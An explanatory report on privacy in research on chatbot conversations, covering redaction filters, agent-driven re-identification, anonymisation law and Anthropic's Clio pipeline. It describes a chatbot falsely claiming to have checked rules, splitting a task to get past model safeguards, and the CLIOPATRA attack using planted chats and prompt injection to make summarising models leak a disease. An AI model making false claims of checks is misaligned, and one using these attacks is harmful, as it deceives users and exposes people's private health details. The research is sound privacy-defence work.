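Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for free download in April 2026, only masks identifying details. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the unredacted text need not leave the machine. The filter splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text. The other 32 cover eight categories of identifier, with four labels each to show whether a token begins, continues or ends an identifier, or is the whole identifier. A second step picks the most likely consistent sequence of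 labels, and users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

The filter's categories are names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for employers, jobs or illnesses. It can also remove too much. In OpenAI's own example, it masks a product's launch date.

OpenAI's (2026) model card for the filter reports recall (the share of identifying tokens that the filter found) and precision (the share of masked tokens that were identifying).

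| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General synthetic benchmark | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after training on 10% of that data set's training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |

The third row partly reflects a mismatch in definitions, because that data set counts only the question's author as private and contains unusual account numbers. Other weaknesses are harder to explain this way. In a test on short synthetic sentences, the filter found only 41% of address tokens, even when the preceding words made it clear that an address would follow. In a similar test across languages, overall recall was 96% for English and between 72% and 82% for eleven other languages. None of these tests used real chatbot conversations, and OpenAI uses a further-trained version for its own work,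 so the error rate on ChatGPT logs could be higher or lower.

Even a filter with the best of these recall figures would leave many identifiers behind at the scale of a chatbot. If a million conversations contain two million identifiers, and recall on whole identifiers is the same as recall on tokens, a filter with 98% recall misses about 40,000 identifiers and one with 79.5% recall misses about 410,000. One miss can undo all the other redactions in a conversation. If Dana's name appeared 20 times and the filter had an independent 2% chance of missing it each time, there would be a 33% chance that it survived somewhere (1 − 0.98^20).

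The misses are unlikely to be independent. A filter that doesn't recognise a name will tend to miss it repeatedly, so the leaks are concentrated in fewer conversations and expose more in each. OpenAI lists uncommon names and regional naming conventions among the likely failures, which means that some groups of users get less protection than others. It warns against treating the filter as anonymisation and recommends keeping human review for medical and legal text, which means a reviewer sees the private details.

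### What remains after the names have gone

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined how much personal information remained in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, after its creators had redacted it with Presidio, an earlier-generation tool. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, no more than one per IP address, and ran a commercial Microsoft detector on them. It detected personally identifiable information in over 70% of the conversations.

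That figure overstates the leak, because the detector also flagged organisations, mistook program code for web addresses, and couldn't tell real names from those of fictional characters. But some of the finds were serious, including a real passport number and access keys for online services that appeared to work. The researchers also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics that such detectors don't cover, such as sexual preferences and drug use, and GPT-4 found at least one in almost 15% of conversations. They checked samples of the positive labels by hand and found 87% correct on average, but this check doesn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

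Ordinary details can identify someone even without a name. In a country of 50 million people, about half are women, one in 60 was born in a given year, one in 2,500 lives in a given town of 20,000, and perhaps one in 500 is an engineer. If these traits were independent, the expected number of people with all four would be 50,000,000 ÷ (2 × 60 × 2,500 × 500), or about 0.3. A woman who fits the description is therefore probably the only one, even before considering other details such as an illness. Real traits are not independent, so a town with a shipyard will have more engineers, but one or two more facts soon narrow the group again.

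Writing habits, such as never using capital letters, also give clues to a user's identity. Details that a stranger can look up do too. For example, a scientist may tell a chatbot about an experiment that sounds unpublished but appears in a paper under their name.

### Re-identification by AI agents

Until recently, following such clues took an investigator hours, which protected most people. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave this task to language models that can search the web.

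In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews, 125 of them with scientists, conducted by Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that asks people how they use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to find the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence. It reported high confidence for seven interviews, and Li accepted six after comparing them with the publications by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of those authors, but some of the matches were to dissertations, which have one author. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

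*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to the agent. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The rate is probably lower for careful users, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding their identity. The researchers also tried to identify 33 of the interviewed scientists, and judged that the agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

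In the largest study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is much lower than Li's 25%, mainly because it counts everyone, including people who said little about their work. Li's rate would be 4.8% if it counted all the scientists.

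Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, used a model to write an imaginary interview with each from public facts, and removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training. High-confidence guesses from the six strongest set-ups with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can tell which guesses to trust. All 822 people have a public profile, so the rate for ordinary chatbot users could be far lower.

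Wen and Li then compared defences on 143 of these interviews, chosen because at least one set-up had identified the person. The table gives the average success of 12 set-ups.

| Defence | Characters changed | People correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A model trained on past attacks masks risky phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% |
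| A model substitutes false details | 0.85% | 34.2% |

A determined attacker could identify more people by trying several models than the averages suggest. In 85.3% of the interviews masked with Presidio, at least one set-up still named the person. Replacing true details with false ones worked best on average, but Wen and Li supplied a list of the facts to replace, which a provider seldom has. Some attackers also treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

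The stronger defences also make model behaviour harder to study. If the software replaces Dana's illness with a different one, the chatbot's wrong advice about her medical examination may appear right. Masking the illness avoids that error, but then the analyst can't judge the advice.

### Legal tests of anonymity

Data protection law in the EU does not cover anonymous data, so a company has good reason to call its data anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

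The draft sets three criteria. "No record isolation" means the data contains no combination of attributes unique to one person. "No linkage" means nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. "No inference" means nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person, beyond what general knowledge would support. One way to check the last criterion is to produce the data again without that person's record and see whether the conclusion still follows, which is the same comparison that differential privacy is based on.

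Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Conversation transcripts will rarely meet the first, since almost any long conversation is unique. Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the company must then assess whether anyone who might obtain it could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of this must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

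Several parts of the draft make this hard to satisfy for published conversations. The EDPB counts colleagues and neighbours among the possible attackers, warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. If even one person in a data set remains identifiable, the whole set counts as personal data unless the company handles that person's records separately. By this standard, one correct match among the 43 would make the Interviewer collection personal data, and Anthropic would need a legal basis, such as consent, to publish it.

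The participants' consent is in dispute. Li points out that the interviewer told people in the general workforce group that their words wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish "de-identified" responses, in line with choices participants make during the session. In its draft, the EDPB tells companies to avoid that word if people are still identifiable.

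Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends a more practical starting point, the motivated intruder test. A company imagines someone trying to identify a person in the data and asks whether they would succeed. The law firm Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation* describes the intruder as reasonably competent, with access to resources such as the internet, and willing to investigate, for instance by questioning people who know the person. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* lets companies ignore purely hypothetical risks, but advises stronger protection for data released publicly than for data shared with known recipients.

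After the 2026 experiments, a realistic test should assume that the intruder has an AI agent. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) combines the British test with the EDPB's criteria to assess published summaries of chats, and assumes that the intruder has the most capable models available.

### WildChat and donated conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies need conversations they can read in full, and the simplest way to get them is to ask users. For WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they first saw an agreement about collecting and sharing their data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they had to consent twice.

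*WildChat* (2024) removed identifying details using Presidio, a named-entity model and custom rules in ten languages. WildChat's creators later added redaction on request and labels for toxic prompts, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026). The public files still include each user's country, state, browser details and hashed IP address. *WildFeedback* (2024) warns that these could link several conversations by the same person. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* linked chats this way to study how people develop stories, but did not try to identify the users.

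A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, covers March 2023 to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. To avoid most of this non-conversational activity, it excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. WildChat is therefore a better record of early ChatGPT models than of current ones, although researchers also replay its prompts with newer models as a stand-in for private traffic.

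The collection leans towards casual and recreational use. Most conversations consist of a single exchange. Story writing is the most common task overall, but Mireshghallah and colleagues found that this is due to a few heavy users, and that requests for explanations are the most common in a sample with one conversation per address. They also suspect that some people came to WildChat to make erotic or forbidden requests that might have got them banned elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that visitors to Hugging Face are probably more technical than most people, and that some may have come from countries where ChatGPT is banned.

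Newer collections have different gaps. SWE-chat, which Wen and Li cite, is a 2026 collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. It should suit research on agents that falsely report finishing their work much better than WildChat, but it can't show how a model treats a lonely or sick user. The Interviewer transcripts cover many occupations, but they record what people say about using AI rather than what the model did.

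How people volunteer their conversations also affects what a dataset contains. WildChat's users agreed to share before they typed anything, so they could hold back secrets. Contributors to ShareGPT, an older collection, chose finished conversations to share, which favours impressive and funny ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues found far more coding and requests for information in ShareGPT than in WildChat.

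Either kind of selection can distort a measured rate. Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of emotional conversations and 0.5% of others, and a fifth of all conversations are emotional. The true prevalence is 1.2%. If users are a tenth as likely to donate emotional conversations as others, emotional conversations make up only 2.4% of the donated sample, and the measured prevalence falls to about 0.6%. Collecting more donations in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias in place.

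A researcher who knew the true share of emotional conversations could give the donated ones more weight and recover the 1.2%. But that share comes from the provider's private logs. The correction also assumes that the model treated people who donated emotional conversations much as it treated those who kept theirs private.

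## Summarising and clustering conversations with a language model

A redacted transcript can still identify its author, so Anthropic's Clio ("Claude insights and observations") doesn't show analysts any transcripts. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, a program groups similar summaries into clusters, and analysts see only a description and a count for each cluster. Anthropic published the method in 2024 and has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

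### From a transcript to a cluster

An analysis starts with a random sample of conversations. For its main 2024 study, Anthropic drew one million conversations from a week in October, all from the free and Pro versions of Claude. Analysts can pick conversations directly, which gives each the same chance of being included. They can also pick individual replies and keep the conversation around each one, which makes a conversation with 40 replies roughly 40 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. Rates from the two kinds of sample therefore aren't comparable. To narrow the sample, analysts can have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

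Suppose Dana's provider runs a system like Clio and samples her conversation. A model then extracts the conversation's facets. A facet is a question the model answers about every conversation, or the answer it gives. In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, for this stage. Some facets have open answers ("What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"), while others have fixed ones, such as the language or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. For open answers, the model is instructed to write at most two sentences and leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns.

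For Dana, the answer might be: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to explain whether an engineer with an inherited muscle disease must tell their employer before a medical examination." This leaves out the town, the ferry company and her wording. It may still mention the disease, because the disease is neither a proper noun nor one of the identifiers listed in the prompt.

The summary also omits the chatbot's false claim to have checked the maritime rules. This omission comes from the question, which asked about the user's request and not the chatbot's conduct, rather than from any privacy protection. A researcher studying deception has to add another facet, such as "Does the assistant claim to have checked a source when its tool record shows no search?" That works only if the summarising model reads the tool record along with the text. Anthropic's paper mentions "special handling"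 for such records but doesn't describe it.

Summaries can also misstate the original conversation. In one of Anthropic's published examples, a WildChat user asked for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the summary gives the clip's topic as digital marketing. The error is harmless here, and the conversation still ended up in a sensible cluster, "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

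Next, a program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It uses a free model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the groups settle. It is trying to minimise

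Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the group that contains it. The result depends on where the centres start, and the algorithm may settle on groups that are good but not the best possible. Analysts choose k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values secret, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

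K-means assigns every summary to a cluster. Dana's joins 4,199 others about health conditions at work. If few others had asked about that, her summary would have gone to the nearest broader cluster, perhaps one about employment law. A rare topic can therefore be absorbed into a larger cluster before any minimum-size rule applies.

Clio then drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the account minimum, one person with 500 similar conversations could fill a cluster alone. According to its August 2026 guidance for researchers, Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

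A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. It must again leave out private information. Dana's summary has about a 1.2% chance (50 ÷ 4,200) of being among the 50 drawn from her cluster. The cluster's name might be "Advise employees on disclosing health conditions to employers", which leaves out her disease too.

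Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Sonnet also arranges them in a hierarchy:

1. A program sorts the cluster names into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the full list may not fit in one prompt.
2. Sonnet proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood and merges duplicates across neighbourhoods.
3. It assigns every cluster to one category, then renames the category to fit what it received.

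The process repeats until only a few categories remain, and the number of categories shrinks by about the same factor each time. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in all, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100.

In the last stage, Sonnet rates the privacy of each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the text could identify a person or a small group, a 3 means that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means that it contains nothing identifying. "Ferry staff with an inherited muscle disease" should get a 1 or a 2. Clio removes clusters that contain private information. The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. Among the examples in Anthropic's prompt, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, while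 one that names a bubble-tea shop gets a 2.

The analyst can browse the surviving clusters as a map or a tree and cross-tabulate them with other facets. If the researcher added the question about false checks, the analyst learns that the answer was yes for 84 of the 4,200 conversations. These counts include Dana's conversation but don't identify it.

The enforcement staff who can trace a cluster back to accounts use a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can view this version's results. The privacy protections described above therefore apply to research and published results, and they do less for users who worry about the provider itself.

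The method is cheap. Anthropic estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. At that rate, analysing the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's 2026 study would have cost about $630, whereas 300 people would have needed nine weeks to read them.

### The 2024 validation

To test whether Clio finds the right topics, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories such as financial planning and theology. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, and Anthropic then had it assign each cluster to one of them. The assignments were right for 94% of conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95% in English to 93% in Georgian. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%.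 Anthropic attributes this partly to the test data, because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations and some categories overlapped.

This test is easier than real use in at least two ways. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one topic, whereas real users move between topics. Clio also received the correct categories at the end instead of having to create its own. When Anthropic had Clio build the whole hierarchy itself, most of the results were sensible, but it placed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

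Anthropic's staff also checked each stage by hand on real data, half of it from random conversations and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety software had flagged.

| What reviewers checked | Amount | Accurate, random | Accurate, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 200 | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of clusters | 183 | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of higher-level categories | 183 | 95% | 99% |

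They judged that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most bad summaries came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The samples were small, probably for a good reason, since each check required a person to read someone's conversation. With 100 random conversations, a measured accuracy of 93% is compatible with a true figure from about 86% to 97%.

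To measure privacy, Anthropic ran its auditing model on a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. The auditor gave a 1 or a 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first summary, but at a rate of 1.5%, a million conversations would still produce about 15,000 summaries with private content that the later stages have to catch.

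The auditor was also a language model. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which had fictional private details added, and it classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the auditor detects names and employers in a description, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are safe from an attacker who combines a harmless-looking one with outside knowledge, because the auditor rates the text without trying to identify anyone.

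Clio also offers no formal privacy guarantee. Anthropic says differential privacy is hard to apply to rich written descriptions, although a later system, Urania, is an attempt to do so. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and an audit by researchers at Imperial College London have since examined how well Clio's layers withstand a deliberate attack.

The accuracy figures also come only from facets about the topic of a conversation, which is a serious limit for alignment research. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic says the original study didn't validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and tells researchers not to cite the published figures in support of them. The 94% is therefore good evidence that Clio can find the cluster of people asking about illness at work, but it is no evidence that a model can tell that Dana's chatbot was lying.

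### Finding misuse and faulty classifiers

Clio's clearest successes concern what users do. Besides the spam network, exposed in September 2024, Anthropic found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Searching for identical text would have missed several of these schemes because the wording varied, but Clio grouped each scheme's conversations together because their summaries were similar. In each case, staff reviewed the accounts before removing them.

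To find errors in its safety classifiers, Anthropic had a model score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was. Analysts then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, and analysts could look for classifier errors in the clusters where the measures differed.

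Some clusters had many flagged conversations but low scores. They included conversations in which job seekers asked for advice on their own CVs, programmers asked about network security, and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* discussed how much damage their characters could do. Other clusters had high scores but too few flagged conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels.

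This comparison assumes the model's score is correct. On the 200 conversations that staff had read, the score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with their ratings, which is good enough for deciding where to look. The comparison can't reveal harmful content that both the scoring model and the classifiers label harmless.

### Values in the Wild

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early attempt to study the model's side of the conversation. It examines which values Claude expresses when a question has no single right answer. The paper defines a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to influence a reply, such as "patient wellbeing" or "historical accuracy".

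The researchers began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those that mostly called for facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant showed in each conversation, using one to four words for each, and separately listed the values the user stated outright. It also classified how the assistant responded to the user's values. The researchers used Clio's privacy rules to remove labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations, and its clustering method to arrange the rest in a hierarchy.

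The result was a list of 3,307 values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, and these were often specific to a particular task. "Healthy boundaries", for example, was strongly associated with relationship advice.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
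|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |

In the remaining conversations the user expressed no clear values. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content.

The rare values were perhaps the most useful for safety. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as "dominance" or "amorality", labels that nobody had to think of in advance. Most such labels appeared about 0.01% of the time, or in roughly 30 conversations each. They were concentrated in a few kinds of task, which suggested that users had found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

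It is less clear how far to trust the common values. Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They agreed with the model's list of Claude's values in 98.8% of cases and with its classification of the response in 90%. But they judged the model's answers without first writing their own, which makes agreement easier, and the study did not measure whether reviewers would agree with each other.

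The reviewers also found cases with no obvious answer, such as whether "religious devotion" is one of Claude's values if it writes a prayer on request. When users asked for persuasive text, the model tended to label Claude as strongly supporting the views in it. Huang and colleagues add that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in another Claude's replies.

A more basic difficulty for someone looking for deception is that the study records the values a reply displays, and a dishonest reply can display good ones. Dana's chatbot said it had checked the current rules, so a model reading the conversation might well credit it with "thoroughness".

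Privacy also limited the analysis, because Clio releases only group totals, not records of individual conversations. The researchers could therefore relate only two facets at a time. To study Claude's values, the user's values and the type of response together, they had to process another 1.5 million conversations, sorting them by response type first. They found that Claude repeated one of the user's stated values in 20.1% of supportive exchanges but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted the user. They did not determine whether this mirroring is polite or sycophantic.

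The Decoder reported that Anthropic repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 309,815 conversations, divided evenly among three newer Claude models and 20 languages. Comparing thousands of values one at a time would be unwieldy, so Anthropic reduced them to a few scales based on which values tend to occur together. For instance, replies labelled "warm" are often also labelled "encouraging". The even split is good for comparing models and languages, but it doesn't show how common a value is in ordinary use, because the least common of the 20 languages counts as much as English.

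### Microsoft's health conversations

Other companies use similar methods. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Software first strips names, addresses, identity numbers and bank details from each transcript, a step that Clio's pipeline doesn't have. A language model then writes a short English summary, and the clustering uses only the summaries and a few extracted attributes. The researchers had a language model form the groups from batches of summaries, instead of using embeddings and k-means.

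They also sorted the conversations into 12 fixed categories of intent, whose percentages are easier to interpret than the sizes of open-ended clusters. About 41% of conversations asked for general health information. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those was about someone else, such as a child or a parent. Emotional questions rose in the evening and at night. The published groups are large. One of the smallest, requests for help booking an appointment, represents about 1,000 conversations by the study's percentages.

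Clinicians labelled a sample to check the categories. The paper says that they agreed with the model but gives no figure, so a reader can't tell how often the model was wrong. The researchers note that the share of personal questions is probably too low, because the model files a question about a drug's side effects under general information when the user doesn't say who takes the drug. The study describes what people ask Copilot and doesn't assess the replies, so it would include a question like Dana's but not the chatbot's false claim.

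### Limits of the clusters

In August 2026, after a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for them. Much of it warns against treating cluster sizes as measurements, and these warnings apply most strongly to research on model behaviour.

The first problem is that a question can presuppose a finding. If a facet asks what the assistant did wrong, the model will name a fault in every conversation, however trivial. In Anthropic's example, a facet asks about users' attitudes to running, and the model might record someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running because reading is done sitting down. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. It advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations with a separate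 classifier before clustering.

The labels also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic built Clio partly to find misuse, and wrote in its prompt for naming categories that those which "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Claude is inclined to report problems even without that instruction. It can label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Labels also tend to reflect the worst conversations in a cluster, so the typical conversation is milder than the label suggests. This bias is useful to a safety team that would rather check a false alarm than miss an attack, but it is a serious flaw in a study of how often a model misbehaves.

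Clusters also differ between runs on the same data, because the wording of summaries varies and k-means draws boundaries through a continuous range of conversations. One run might put 2,000 conversations in a cluster called "claimed to verify information without doing so", while the next puts 1,200 there and the other 800 under "overstated certainty about regulations". Anyone comparing the two clusters would wrongly conclude that false claims had fallen by 40%.

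Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. If Dana had first spent an hour planning a holiday in the same conversation, her question about the medical examination might not appear in the results. And because the method summarises each conversation separately, it cannot show a user growing dependent on a chatbot over several weeks.

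Researchers could correct many of these errors if they could read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster, but the privacy design prevents that. Anthropic acknowledges that the results depend heavily on how a question is worded and that mistakes caused by poor wording are hard to catch. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the transcripts. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from the University of Oxford's team because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

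Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-category classifiers, then using open-ended clusters to explore what each category contains. To study false claims like the one Dana received, a researcher would ask a language model whether the assistant in each conversation claimed to have made a check that it hadn't, allow the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and count the results. Clustering only the "yes" conversations might then show which kinds of check the assistant tends to invent. The count depends on the language model's judgement, so somebody has to test that judgement on conversations people are allowed to read.

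## Attacks on summary systems and audits of them

Anthropic concedes that none of Clio's privacy protections is reliable alone. Clio's 2024 design applies four in sequence: privacy instructions for the model that summarises conversations, a minimum cluster size, similar instructions for the model that describes clusters, and an auditing model. Anthropic called this "defense in depth" and reported that it had reduced leaks to "undetectable levels" in a test on 5,000 conversations. The strength of the combination depends on how often the protections fail on the same conversations.

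*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If layer i misses a leak with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the leak gets past all of them with probability m₁ × m₂ × m₃ and so on. Four layers that each miss 10% of leaks would together miss only one in 10,000. Without independence, the chance of getting past two layers is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed),

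and the second factor is close to 1 if both layers overlook the same things. Four layers with identical blind spots would still miss 10% of leaks, a thousand times as many as the first calculation predicts.

Three of Clio's four layers are language models, which may well apply similar standards for what counts as private. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that failures could be correlated across layers but calls this unlikely. That may be reasonable for accidents, which are all the test on 5,000 conversations could measure, but an attacker can look for an input that defeats every layer at once. The test was also small. If those conversations produced 100 clusters, for example, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%.

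### Planted marker strings

Researchers can measure accidental leaks by planting unique markers, called canaries, in the conversations and looking for them in the published text. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries at a rate of 60%. The canaries were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short phrases. One program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, and another described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Mehta counted a leak whenever a canary appeared word for word in a description.

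Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. But each description quoted so few conversations that only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked, so the risk to any one user was small.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran pattern-matching redaction on the remaining descriptions. This stopped all the leaks and cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Mehta applied both protections at once, but the figures suggest that redaction stopped most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two of the original clusters had not leaked. If the clustering was the same in both runs, the size limit alone would have left at least 30 leaking clusters. The redaction program also had patterns for canary-like strings, which made the canaries easier to detect.

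The benchmark is a good check for systems that quote their users. It is less informative about Clio because Mehta's set-up used no language model and counted only exact matches. A description such as "ferry staff with an inherited muscle disease" would have passed.

### A planted crowd around one conversation

Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz tested a deliberate attack in *CLIOPATRA*. Suppose Dana's manager suspects that she has discussed her health with a chatbot. The manager knows her age and sex and has noticed that she tires easily. The manager uses fake accounts to plant conversations that resemble the one Dana probably had, so that the system puts hers in the same cluster. The planted text also contains instructions for the models that write the summaries to mention the detail the manager doesn't know, a technique known as prompt injection.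 When the provider publishes its clusters, the manager finds the planted one and reads Dana's disease in its description.

A minimum cluster size doesn't prevent this attack, because fake accounts count towards it. If the minimum is 50 and the manager supplies 49 conversations, Dana's is the only real one in the cluster. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, points out in *Research highlight* that specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Using prompt injection to make the summarising models reveal the secret is new. Desfontaines adds that Anthropic's original privacy analysis missed planted conversations entirely.

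Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of Clio from Anthropic's published description and attacked that, so they targeted no real users. They drew 100 patients from a synthetic medical data set covering 47 diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a chat for each patient, mentioning their age, sex, symptoms and disease. The researchers mixed each of these target chats with the planted chats and 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, then ran the system. They repeated the experiment with models from four families: Qwen, Gemma, LLaMA and Claude.

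In the main experiment, the attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, as well as the list of possible diseases and the minimum cluster size of 50. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess each patient's disease from the same facts about the patient, without seeing any clusters. It was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets that joined the planted cluster | Diseases correctly named | Targets answered when the attacker could abstain | Correct among those answers |
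|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The figures for correctly named diseases include some correct guesses, since the attacker guessed when the clusters revealed nothing. The last two columns come from a simpler version of the attack, which searched the descriptions for exact words and gave no answer if it found none. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time, whereas guessing would have been right for four of the 17. With only 17 answers, the true precision could be as low as 84%. Even so, an attacker who knows which answers to trust is much more dangerous than one who is right 39% of the time but can't tell which answers are correct.

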